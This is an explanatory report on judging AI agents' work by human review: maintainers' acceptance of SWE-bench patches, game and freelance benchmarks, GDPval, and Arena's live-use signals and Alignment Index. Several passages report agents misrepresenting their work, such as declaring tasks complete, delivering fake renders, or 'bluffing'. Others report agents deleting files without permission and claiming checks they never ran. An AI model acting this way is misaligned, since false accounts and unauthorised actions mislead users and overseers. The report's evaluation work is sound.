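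Fixed reference models can correct for much of this. For 18 models with enough votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the rise on pairs that didn't include each model left 0.19 points. An evaluator of agents could do the same by keeping a few old agents in the comparison. If reviewers' approval of a new agent falls by 10 points and their approval of the old ones falls by 9, only about 1 point of the new agent's drop is left to explain. An old agent's tools may have changed, so saved runs would be a better reference. Reviewers could then judge exactly the same work each year.

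## Work that passes automatic checks and fails human review

A project might refuse an agent's patch even if it passes every test. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated how often this happens. It asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, to review patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and they accepted about two in five. Later work on browser games and freelance projects has found similar gaps between what an automatic grader passes and what people want.

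### METR's maintainer study

METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. Those projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

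The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would a real contribution, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They gave a main reason for each rejection and estimated how close the patch was to one they could merge. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have been able to tell from the style. Maintainers often saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

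The review differed from normal practice in two ways. Projects usually run tests and style checks automatically on every contribution, but METR couldn't keep those tools working on old versions of the code. It told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to review the patches without the other checks. Because nobody had told the agents to write tests, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favours the agents.

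METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. But on average they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about final details on which maintainers differ.

### What the normalisation does

Even good human patches often failed this review. Maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate gets a normalised score of 50%, meaning that maintainers accept its patches half as often as the human ones. Test scores don't change, since every human patch passes the tests.

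On this scale, the agents' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher on average than their acceptance rates. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. Dividing by 0.68 therefore raised the average acceptance rate by 10.7 points, which implies a raw rate of about 23%, a normalised rate of about 33% and an average test score of about 58%. Out of every 100 tasks, the agents passed the tests on about 58, and the maintainers would have merged about 23 of those patches. If they had accepted them at the same 68% rate as human patches, they would have merged about 39.

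The 24.2-point gap has a standard error of 2.7, but this excludes the uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 human patches, the 95% interval for the 68% baseline runs from about 54% to 80%. Replacing 68% with those endpoints would give a gap of 16 or 29 points. So the gap is real, but its size is less certain than the published standard error suggests. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches as code from their project. If that made them more generous, the baseline is too high and the normalised gap is too large.

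METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one issue. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found overly strict tests far more often, though it looked only at tasks that a model kept failing. More wrongful rejections would narrow the overall gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, but they wouldn't change what the maintainers thought of the patches that passed.

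### Reasons for rejection and the trend over time

The maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for not fixing the issue properly. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many of the rejected patches had functional errors, so the objections were not only about style.

The mix of reasons maintainers gave for rejecting patches changed between models. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although it would have looked like a clear advance on test scores alone. Maintainers rejected many of its additional passing patches solely for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker in that area than the Anthropic models.

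Acceptance rates also rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

| Sample | Average gap (points, normalised) | How much faster test scores rose (points a year) | Standard error of that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
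| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The gap appears in all three projects. Without GPT-5, the difference in trend falls to 4.1 points a year, well below its standard error, and in scikit-learn the difference has the opposite sign.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. In order of release, the five models' maintainer-based horizons were 2, 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes. A blog post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, questions whether the merge rates follow the gentle upward slope that METR drew through them. Five models are too few to settle that, and METR describes the horizon trend as extremely noisy.

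The study has other limits. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. All the runs used one harness, and the newest model dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better.

### A smaller study and what happens after a merge

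The earlier study by METR (2025) used harder tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects. The human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The model's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, one per task, and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of these still got the core functionality wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or type errors. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable. If that rough estimate is right, a patch that passes the tests but isn't mergeable can still save a developer most of the work.

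This result may be worse than the one from 2026 because the human fixes for these tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample, and because both projects have strict standards. The reviewers also weren't maintainers and knew that an agent had written the code.

Maintainers also miss faults. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent contributions after developers had merged them. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times the odds for human contributions to the same projects, and little at the time of the merge indicated which ones would. Claims about speed are better checked by measuring than by having a maintainer read the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that agents claimed would make code run faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, but nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

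### Games that work and games people like

Software can also pass its tests without being enjoyable to use. In 3D GameDev Arena, Bai and colleagues gave coding agents 108 written specifications for browser games in 14 genres. The agents started each game from an empty folder and typically worked on it for several hours.

Bai and colleagues fixed the functional requirements before any agent started. For example, a player in one game must not be able to damage the opponent's base while its turret is standing. Because each agent organised its code differently, test writers had to adapt the tests to each finished game. The tests call the game's code or send it scripted key presses in an invisible browser, without checking the rendered image, so they can confirm that the turret rule works but not that the player can see the turret.

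A model judge then scored recordings of each game on visual presentation and how clearly the game responded to the player. Finally, people played pairs of games and voted.

| Model and harness | Functional tests | Model judge, presentation | Model judge, playability | Players' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex CLI | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
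| Kimi K3, Kimi CLI | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3, Zcode | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

The last column is the expected win rate against an average opponent. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on the functional tests, but players preferred Astra's games by a wide margin. GLM-5.3 did worse than Kimi K3 on the tests and with the model judge, but better with players.

The two findings aren't equally secure. Bai and colleagues don't report how many votes they collected. Before adjustment for opponents, Astra won 66.2% of its comparisons and Kimi K3 won 27.4%. With only 50 independent comparisons for each model, that difference would be about four standard errors. GLM-5.3's unadjusted win rate was 30.6%, 3.2 points above Kimi K3's, and it would take around 1,500 comparisons for each model to distinguish the two. Their adjusted scores are further apart but also noisier. The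 reversal between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could therefore be chance.

### Does testing the running game explain it?

Bai and colleagues attribute the gap between test results and player preferences to how the agents debugged their games. Type checks and isolated unit tests made up 63.5% of Kimi K3's debugging commands, and these can all pass without the game drawing a frame. The two agents that players preferred used such checks for around 10% of their debugging commands and mostly ran full builds with tests. Bai and colleagues argue that full builds and live browser checks expose bad camera angles and broken controls.

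This explanation is plausible, but it fits the same data less well when live browser checks are counted separately. These checks made up 8.1% of debugging commands for GPT-6.1 Sol and 11.4% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 16.9% for Kimi K3 and 21.1% for GLM-5.3. Given the average number of commands, that is about 15 live checks per game for each of the preferred agents and 25 to 28 for the other two. So the agents whose games players liked less seem to have opened them in a browser more often. The explanation only works if a full build with tests reveals much of what a player would notice.

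Debugging also can't explain why players put GLM-5.3 above Kimi K3, because the two divided their commands in nearly the same way.

With only four agents, many other explanations fit equally well. The two preferred agents both use OpenAI models and run in Codex CLI, and neither model ran in any other harness. They also wrote far less code, with a median below 3,000 lines per game, compared with 7,572 for Kimi K3 and 13,824 for GLM-5.3. Running Kimi K3 in Codex CLI would help separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. A more direct test of the explanation would have the same agent build each game twice, once with instructions to play it before finishing, and let people vote between the two versions.

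### GDPval: experts compare an agent's work with a professional's

Most professional work has no test suite. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years of experience. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, made by a professional. The deliverables took about seven hours each to make, on average.

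For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from models and people. One comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons.

Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions, and GPT-5 because of its formatting. The graders agreed 71% of the time, so the verdicts depended a good deal on who was judging. The graders may also have recognised some of the models, since Grok's output occasionally included its name.

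Those models are all out of date, and more recent scores under the GDPval name can mean something different. In GDPval-AA, which *WorkFactory* (2026) uses, a model judge compares agents' deliverables with each other, and the results are converted to Elo ratings. A high rating means the judge preferred an agent's work to other agents' work, and doesn't show how a professional would rate it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) still compares agents' work with a human's, but it also uses a model judge. That judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. This is close to the rate at which experts agree with each other, but with so few comparisons the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

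### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took the original freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Three trained evaluators judge each project by majority vote. Each sees the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the agent's work, and decides whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

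The best agent passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from November, which are 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the increase may come from changes to the set-up. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised each deliverable and sent it back for revision. Clients would presumably use the best set-up available, so the later scores are a fair guide to what agents can do, but they don't separate improvement in the models from improvement in the set-up.

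Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about as often. If the 94.4% comes from the early agents, it doesn't show that evaluators can agree on which deliverables are acceptable. Now that acceptance rates are near 40%, measuring agreement again would be much more informative.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with a model judge that opens the files in real applications. It adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate on four older agents roughly matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer agents.

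| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

This is a real case of the problem described earlier, where a correction that works for one agent fails for its successor. The judge still ranked the agents in roughly the right order, but it accepted two to three times as many projects as people did. Anyone relying on it would have greatly overestimated how much of the work was ready for a client.

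### Better than a person, or good enough

An agent's win rate against a human can differ widely from its acceptance rate for the same work. Suppose an agent and a professional each write 100 reports. A client would accept 80 of the agent's reports but prefers the professional's in 70 of the 100 pairs, so the agent's acceptance rate is 80% and its win rate is 30%. Against a more skilled professional, the agent's win rate would fall and its acceptance rate would stay the same. Against a careless professional, an agent could win most pairs even if no client would pay for its reports.

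METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge each patch, which gives an acceptance rate. GDPval's graders chose the better of two deliverables, which gives a win rate. The Remote Labor Index combines the two criteria, requiring the agent's work to be both acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's. Work can therefore fail even if a client would have been content with it at a lower price.

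The score an agent needs to match a human also differs between GDPval and METR's study. If two equally good professionals tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win or tie in 60%, so an agent could win or tie in 50% of comparisons on GDPval and still be behind. In METR's study, an agent would have needed a raw acceptance rate of 68% to match the human patches.

Even a perfect score on such benchmarks wouldn't mean that an agent could do the whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, whereas an employee often has to find out what is needed. Epoch AI has tried grading agents on its own staff's regular work, such as planning research projects, by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1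 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) tested six models in a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and found that none met the standard for an employee. These results come from one organisation's tasks, but they show that current agents can do much of what a task requires and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

### What the checks missed, and whether better ones would help

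The faults people found in these studies fall into five groups. A better program could easily detect some of them, but recognizing others takes knowledge or taste that nobody has written down.

Work may fail to do what the person wanted, as with the patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue and the GDPval deliverables that ignored instructions. Stricter tests can catch such faults when the requirement is explicit. At the Remote Labor Index's launch, 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete, for example because a video stopped early, and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. A program could catch many of these by opening each file and comparing it with the brief, but it can't test for a wish the client never expressed. A maintainer may know from years on a project why an apparently correct fix is wrong, and a test can check for that only after someone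 has explained it.

A change may also damage other parts of the system. Automatic checks can help most with this group of failures, because a program can compare far more of the system before and after a change than a person could read. SWE-bench already tests features that used to work, but maintainers judged that some patches that passed those tests still broke other code. Broader tests would catch more of this damage. So would a check that lists every file or database entry the agent changed and fails any change outside the task. If code is supposed to run faster, a program can time it.

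The tests that agents write for their own patches also need checking. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests that came with the merged fixes passed on the unfixed code in 17 of 28 cases, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. Running every new test on the unfixed code, as SWE-bench did when choosing tasks, would expose this.

Poor maintainability is harder to detect. Programs can flag bad formatting, type errors and untested code, which covers much of what METR's staff found in 2025. But it takes judgement to see that code is needlessly long, or that it will make the next change difficult. Rejecting code on a simple count of warnings would also exclude work that developers want. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of agents' contributions that reorganised code, and many of the merged ones introduced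 new warnings while removing old ones. A model judge could look for the remaining problems, but someone would have to check its verdicts against those of each project's maintainers, since their standards differ.

Some work is correct but unpleasant or difficult to use. A program can detect the crudest cases by displaying the result and inspecting it. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made for GDPval contained stray black squares. After Patwardhan and colleagues changed the prompt, partly to make the model check its files as images, the squares disappeared and its win rate against humans rose by 5 points. Automatic checks are less reliable for finer judgements. In 3D GameDev Arena, the model judge detected that Kimi K3's games looked worse than GPT-6 Astra's, a difference the functional tests had missed, but it also rated Kimi K3 well above GLM-5.3, which players didn't. The judge was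 given only short, silent clips, while people played the whole game. A better automatic player might narrow this difference, but people will probably still have to judge whether a game is fun.

Finally, an agent may misrepresent its work. DeepSeek-R1 may have done this in BrowserArena when it declared tasks complete without mentioning the banner in its way. One Remote Labor Index project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. Gemini and Grok often promised GDPval deliverables that they didn't provide. A program can easily catch a missing file, and a model judge can compare an agent's claims with the record of what it did. The bathroom picture is harder to catch, because the judge has to open the 3D project and notice that the picture couldn't have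 come from it. The Center for AI Safety thinks a judge that can't operate the software reliably won't do this. This check should become easier as models get better at using such software, though the agents producing the work will also improve.

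## Scoring agents from what happens in real use

Expert reviews like METR's and GDPval's cover few runs, because judging one piece of work can take an hour. Since June 2026, Arena, best known for ranking chat models by blind votes, has used a quicker source of human judgement. For its Agent Arena leaderboard, it gives each user one randomly chosen agent and scores the agent from what happens while they work together.

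### Why side-by-side votes get expensive

A user can read two chat answers and vote in about a minute. To compare two agents, the user has to wait for both to finish, and someone has to pay for both runs. On the current leaderboard, Arena (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $11.57 and 23.6 minutes per task and Claude Opus 5.5 at $8.11 and 20.7 minutes, so a single vote between them would cost about $20.

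Work that spans several turns is even harder to compare. After the first reply, a user might tell one agent that it misread a file and ask the other for a different chart, and from then on the two are doing different tasks. If the user continues with only one of them, any later comparison starts from that agent's work. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes such a bias in its chat rankings. Arena had converted 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons of two models, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier turns. Arena now estimates this advantage in the Bradley–Terry fit and removes it.

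Agents also change what they work on. Each agent can have its own copy of a folder. But according to Arena, users have been able to connect Agent Mode, the part of the site where agents run, to Gmail and their calendars since October, and two agents told to answer the same customer would send two emails.

A single run avoids these problems and produces plenty of evidence, including button clicks, complaints, corrections and failed commands. But the evaluator then has to compare agents that attempted different tasks.

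### How Agent Arena estimates an improvement

Arena solves this with random assignment, as in a medical trial:

1. A user starts a session, and the system draws an agent at random with known probabilities. So far only the main model varies. The method also allows for drawing the tools, the system prompt and the harness, each independently.
2. The user works with that agent for as many turns as they like, on one task or several.
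3. Software extracts five signals from the record, such as whether the user approved the result.
4. For each signal, Arena compares the model's average outcome with a baseline, which is normally the average over all models with equal weight.
5. Arena averages the differences across the signals. The result is the model's "net improvement".

Users can't reserve a favourite model for their hardest work, as they can on DSArena. Each model gets roughly the same mix of users and tasks, so if one model does better by more than chance would explain, the model itself is the likely cause.

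For model m, the estimate for one signal can be written as:

τ(m) = [Σₘ Y/p] / [Σₘ 1/p] − [Σ Y/p] / [Σ 1/p]

Y is a session's outcome and p is the probability of drawing the session's model. The first two sums cover only the sessions with model m, and the last two cover all sessions. Dividing by p stops frequently drawn models from dominating the baseline. The estimator is "self-normalised", meaning it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions.

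Suppose three models share 1,000 sessions, and the outcome is whether the user approved the result.

| Model | Chance of a draw | Sessions | Approved | Approval rate | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 500 | 300 | 60% | +5 points |
| B | 30% | 300 | 165 | 55% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 200 | 100 | 50% | −5 points |

Users approved 56.5% of all sessions, but that figure gives A the most weight because the system drew A most often. Weighting the sessions to correct for this gives a baseline of 55%, the simple average of the three approval rates. A's improvement has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so its 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 9 points.

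The weights would matter if Agent Arena sampled its best models more often, as Arena does for its chat rankings. Without weights, sampling a strong model more often would raise the baseline and make that model's improvement over it look smaller.

Net improvement depends on which other models are being compared, however. If a fourth model with an approval rate of 75% joined, the baseline would rise to 60% and A's score would fall from +5 to 0, even though A hadn't changed. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so scores can change when the users or their tasks change.

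### Who uses it and which models lead

In one week around the launch, Arena counted 128,244 sessions containing 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5%, followed by research (10.8%) and planning (10.6%). About a quarter of sessions used no tools, so the leaderboard partly measures ordinary chat. In 8% of sessions, the final turn had at least a million tokens of input.

Arena (2026) had covered 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models by August 13. Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning led with a net improvement of 12.19%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 12.01%. Opus 5 had been on the leaderboard for only two weeks, so its 0.18-point lead is weak evidence that it is better.

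In November Arena replaced the percentages with an index. These are some of the 76 models on it in early December:

| Rank | Model | Index | Task completion score | Cost per task | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,432 | 1,333 | $11.57 | 23.6 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,359 | 1,312 | $8.11 | 20.7 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), preliminary | 1,315 | 1,300 | $2.86 | 10.6 |
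| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,307 | 1,289 | $2.38 | 12.2 |
| 7 | GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1,277 | 1,284 | $6.95 | 13.9 |
| 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | 1,238 | 1,225 | $1.08 | 11.8 |

Fable 5.2 leads by 73 points on the index but by only 21 on task completion, so much of its overall lead seems to come from the other three signals, which cover praise, corrections and command-line errors. Someone who mainly wants the task done might reasonably choose Gemini 4 Carbon, which costs about a fifth as much. Fable 5.2's lead is larger for coding work, at 107 points on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which draws on 1,064,228 sessions.

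The numbers come from signals in separate sessions, so they shouldn't be read as Elo ratings, although they look like them. On an Elo scale, a 73-point lead would mean a 60% chance of winning a vote.

### What each signal stands for

Arena has revised some of the signals since June, but the original definitions show what such evidence can and can't establish. Bash is a common program for running typed commands.

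| Signal | Definition in June | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on approve or disapprove for the task | The user may not have noticed an error |
| Praise vs. complaint | Success if the user praises the work more than they complain | Some people are polite about bad work |
| Steerability | The user corrects the agent and accepts its fix | The fix may not work |
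| Bash recovery | The number of further commands until one succeeds after an error | The successful command may have nothing to do with the error |
| Tool hallucination | Failure if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | A made-up result from a real tool doesn't count |

In the invented hotel example, Agent B wrote a polished message about a room it had never booked. A user who believed it would click approve, perhaps reply "perfect", and make no corrections. B also called only real tools and ran no bash commands, so it would do well on every signal that applied, while Agent A, which did book the room, might get a complaint about its jumbled summary. The user would not discover the missing booking until Friday, long after the session had ended.

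Arena has seen milder versions of this. When a request has several parts, agents usually cover them all, and when they fail, they typically leave one incomplete. Less often, an agent presents incomplete work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing".

A session without feedback is harder to interpret than one with an approval, because the user may have got what they wanted or may have given up. Randomly assigning users to models doesn't solve this, because the model itself affects who clicks. Suppose two models each succeed in 700 of 1,000 sessions. With the first, users click approve in 10% of the successful sessions and disapprove in 30% of the failed ones, so 70 of the 160 clicks, or 44%, are approvals. The second model's failures are harder to spot, so users click disapprove in only 10% of them. It gets 70 approvals and 30 disapprovals, or 70% approval. Its approval rate is 26 points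 higher even though both models succeed equally often.

Evaluators could pick some sessions at random and ask those users a few days later whether the work had held up. This would be better than counting silent sessions as successes or as failures, which would only be a guess. Some users wouldn't reply, but the answers would at least come from people who had tried to use the result.

Arena has fixed a related fault in two other signals. One of them, steerability, originally covered only turns that followed a correction, so a model got no credit for getting things right the first time. Suppose one model needs 10 corrections and fixes 8 of the mistakes, while another needs 40 and fixes 36. The second would have scored higher under the old method, 90% against 80%, although it made four times as many mistakes and left twice as many unfixed. Since September 30, the signal has covered every turn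 that Arena can judge, and repeated corrections count for more than one-off ones.

Bash recovery had the same weakness, because it ignored sessions in which nothing went wrong. On October 12 Arena renamed it Bash Reliability and began measuring failures per command, and many models' scores shifted. Tool hallucination isn't among the four signals that now make up the index.

### Can software read the signals correctly?

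The October change also dealt with mistakes in the extraction. Arena's old rules for spotting failed commands had flagged correct tests and empty searches as errors and missed real errors inside chains of commands. A model judge now examines each command's purpose, its outcome and the cause of any error.

A model judge is probably better at this than fixed rules, but it may have its own biases. In separate work on comparing answers, Arena found that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This bias may be much weaker for a narrow question, such as whether a command failed, but it could matter more when the judge has to decide whether a user who writes "fine, leave it" is accepting the result or giving up.

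Arena's June description of the method doesn't report how often the extracted signals match human labels. The intervals beside the scores don't account for extraction errors, which more sessions won't reduce. Having people label sessions from several models blind could show whether the software misses more complaints about some models than about others.

### The Arena Alignment Index

Users can approve work without knowing what the agent did, so Arena launched a second index, the Arena Alignment Index, on October 8 to measure misconduct. It covers 27 models in 90,000 real sessions, and its signals include unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations of models did better than older ones. Arena still found leading models deleting files without permission and claiming to have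 run checks they hadn't.

This index would be much more likely to catch Agent B's lie, because it doesn't rely on the user noticing it. Good behaviour and user approval also don't always go together. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best models on alignment in October but ranked only tenth on December's Agent Arena Index, though several of the models above it are newer.

The rates of rare failures are hard to estimate precisely. The 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model. If a model deleted files without permission in 0.5% of its sessions, that would be about 17 cases, and the 95% interval for the rate would be roughly 0.3% to 0.8%. Another model would have to do it about twice as often for the difference to be clear.

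False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose 1% of sessions are bad and a detector is right 93% of the time on both good and bad sessions, roughly the average accuracy of Yang and colleagues' detector. In 1,000 sessions, it would catch about 9 of the 10 bad ones and wrongly flag about 69 good ones. A ranking based on its raw counts would mostly reflect which models trigger false alarms. People would need to check the flagged sessions, which is feasible for a few hundred but expensive for thousands.

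### AutoEval: predicting votes before people cast them

Real use also takes time to accumulate, so a new model has no score on its first day. In July, Arena introduced AutoEval, which predicts how people would vote. It covers Arena's text, vision, image and coding rankings, where votes between two responses still decide the score, but it does not cover Agent Arena.

AutoEval relies on a reward model, a model trained on millions of human votes to give any response to a prompt a single score. To rate a new model, Arena takes real prompts and existing responses from its site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both responses, and the difference becomes a fraction of a vote:

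P(new response wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_new − s_old))

If the new response scores 0.5 higher, it gets 62% of the vote and the old one gets 38%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to two responses instead of two agents. Arena then combines the predicted votes with real votes on other models and calculates ratings in the usual way. The new model's score carries an "AutoEval" label until enough people have voted on the model, and their votes then update the score.

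Arena checked the predictions by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to rate models released later. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98, and most predicted scores fell well within the intervals of the actual scores. Testing on later models is the right design because it matches how Arena uses the system. However, the correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because a mix of strong and weak models is easy to rank roughly.

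The results for pairs of models are more informative. Among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two every time their real scores differed by more than 15 points, and over 90% of the time when they differed by more than 10. A 10-point lead means winning just 51.4% of votes, so AutoEval can usually detect even small differences in preference. It can't reliably order models within 5 points of each other, but human votes don't reliably order them either.

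AutoEval's accuracy could fade as people's standards change. Arena lists this among its difficulties, along with ambiguous ties and votes at the end of long conversations that may reflect something that happened early on. The reward model also learns voters' preferences, so if they like bold text or irrelevant citations, it should predict that they will continue to.

Developers can also train on the same preferences. Arena used 5 million of its own votes to improve an image model, FLUX.2-dev, which then reached second place on Arena's live image ranking. People preferred the new images, so the rank was valid by the leaderboard's own standard. But a model trained to score well on a reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. AutoEval's predictions for that model would then be too high until human votes corrected them.

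Extending AutoEval to agents would be difficult. A new model can answer an old prompt, but in an old session the user's later messages respond to what a different agent did. Evaluators would therefore have to simulate the user, and τ²-Bench showed that simulated users make mistakes.

### Arena's commercial interest

Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. In June 2026 Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena launched the Alignment Index in the same announcement as a $200 million investment that valued the company at $3.1 billion.

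Arena also offers Max, a router that sends each request to whichever model should handle it best. Arena measures Max on its own leaderboard and promotes it as matching the leading models in Agent Arena at 37% lower cost.

None of this shows that Arena has favoured a customer or its own router. But it has a reason to keep large customers happy, and Agent Arena involves more decisions that outsiders can't easily check than a vote count does. Arena chooses the signals, their definitions and their weights, and the October change to one signal moved many models on the leaderboard. It helps that Arena announces such changes with reasons and has promised to publish recalculated past scores. To extract the signals again, though, outsiders would need the original sessions, which contain users' private work. An independent auditor could do this with a sample of sessions without making them public.

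### Acceptance of agents' pull requests

Developers also show their judgement of an agent's work when they decide whether to merge its pull request on GitHub. Merging is a greater commitment than clicking approve, because the developer has to deal with the consequences of using the code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* found a merge rate of 73.5%, while METR's maintainers accepted roughly two in five test-passing patches, a far lower rate.

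The kind of work explains some of this difference, since METR's patches had to fix reported issues. Selection probably explains some of it too, because developers often look at an agent's work before they open a pull request, so many of the worst attempts are never counted. Some people merge their agent's code into their own project with little review. Others repair the code first and the agent gets credit for the repaired version, whereas METR's maintainers saw the agents' patches unedited.

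Comparing agents by merge rate is even riskier, because developers choose which agent gets which job. Suppose developers merge 90% of Agent X's 90 documentation pull requests and 50% of its 10 pull requests for new features. They merge 95% of Agent Y's 20 documentation pull requests and 60% of its 80 for new features. Agent Y does better on both kinds of work, but its overall merge rate is 67%, compared with 86% for Agent X. Agent Arena's random assignment prevents this mistake.

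The rate also depends on how the evaluator treats undecided cases. If developers have merged 60 of an agent's 100 pull requests, closed 15 and left 25 open, its merge rate is 60% of all requests but 80% of those decided. Open requests may be recent, or nobody may think them worth reviewing. Waiting a fixed time, such as 60 days, before counting each request would at least treat old and new agents alike.

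Pull requests have a clear advantage over Agent Arena's sessions because the project keeps a record of what happens next. *Who Finishes the Job?* used such records, and its odds ratio implies that if 10% of people's merged contributions later needed a fix, about 15% of agents' would. Agent Arena could collect similar evidence by checking whether returning users kept the files an agent made, changed them, or asked another agent to start again.
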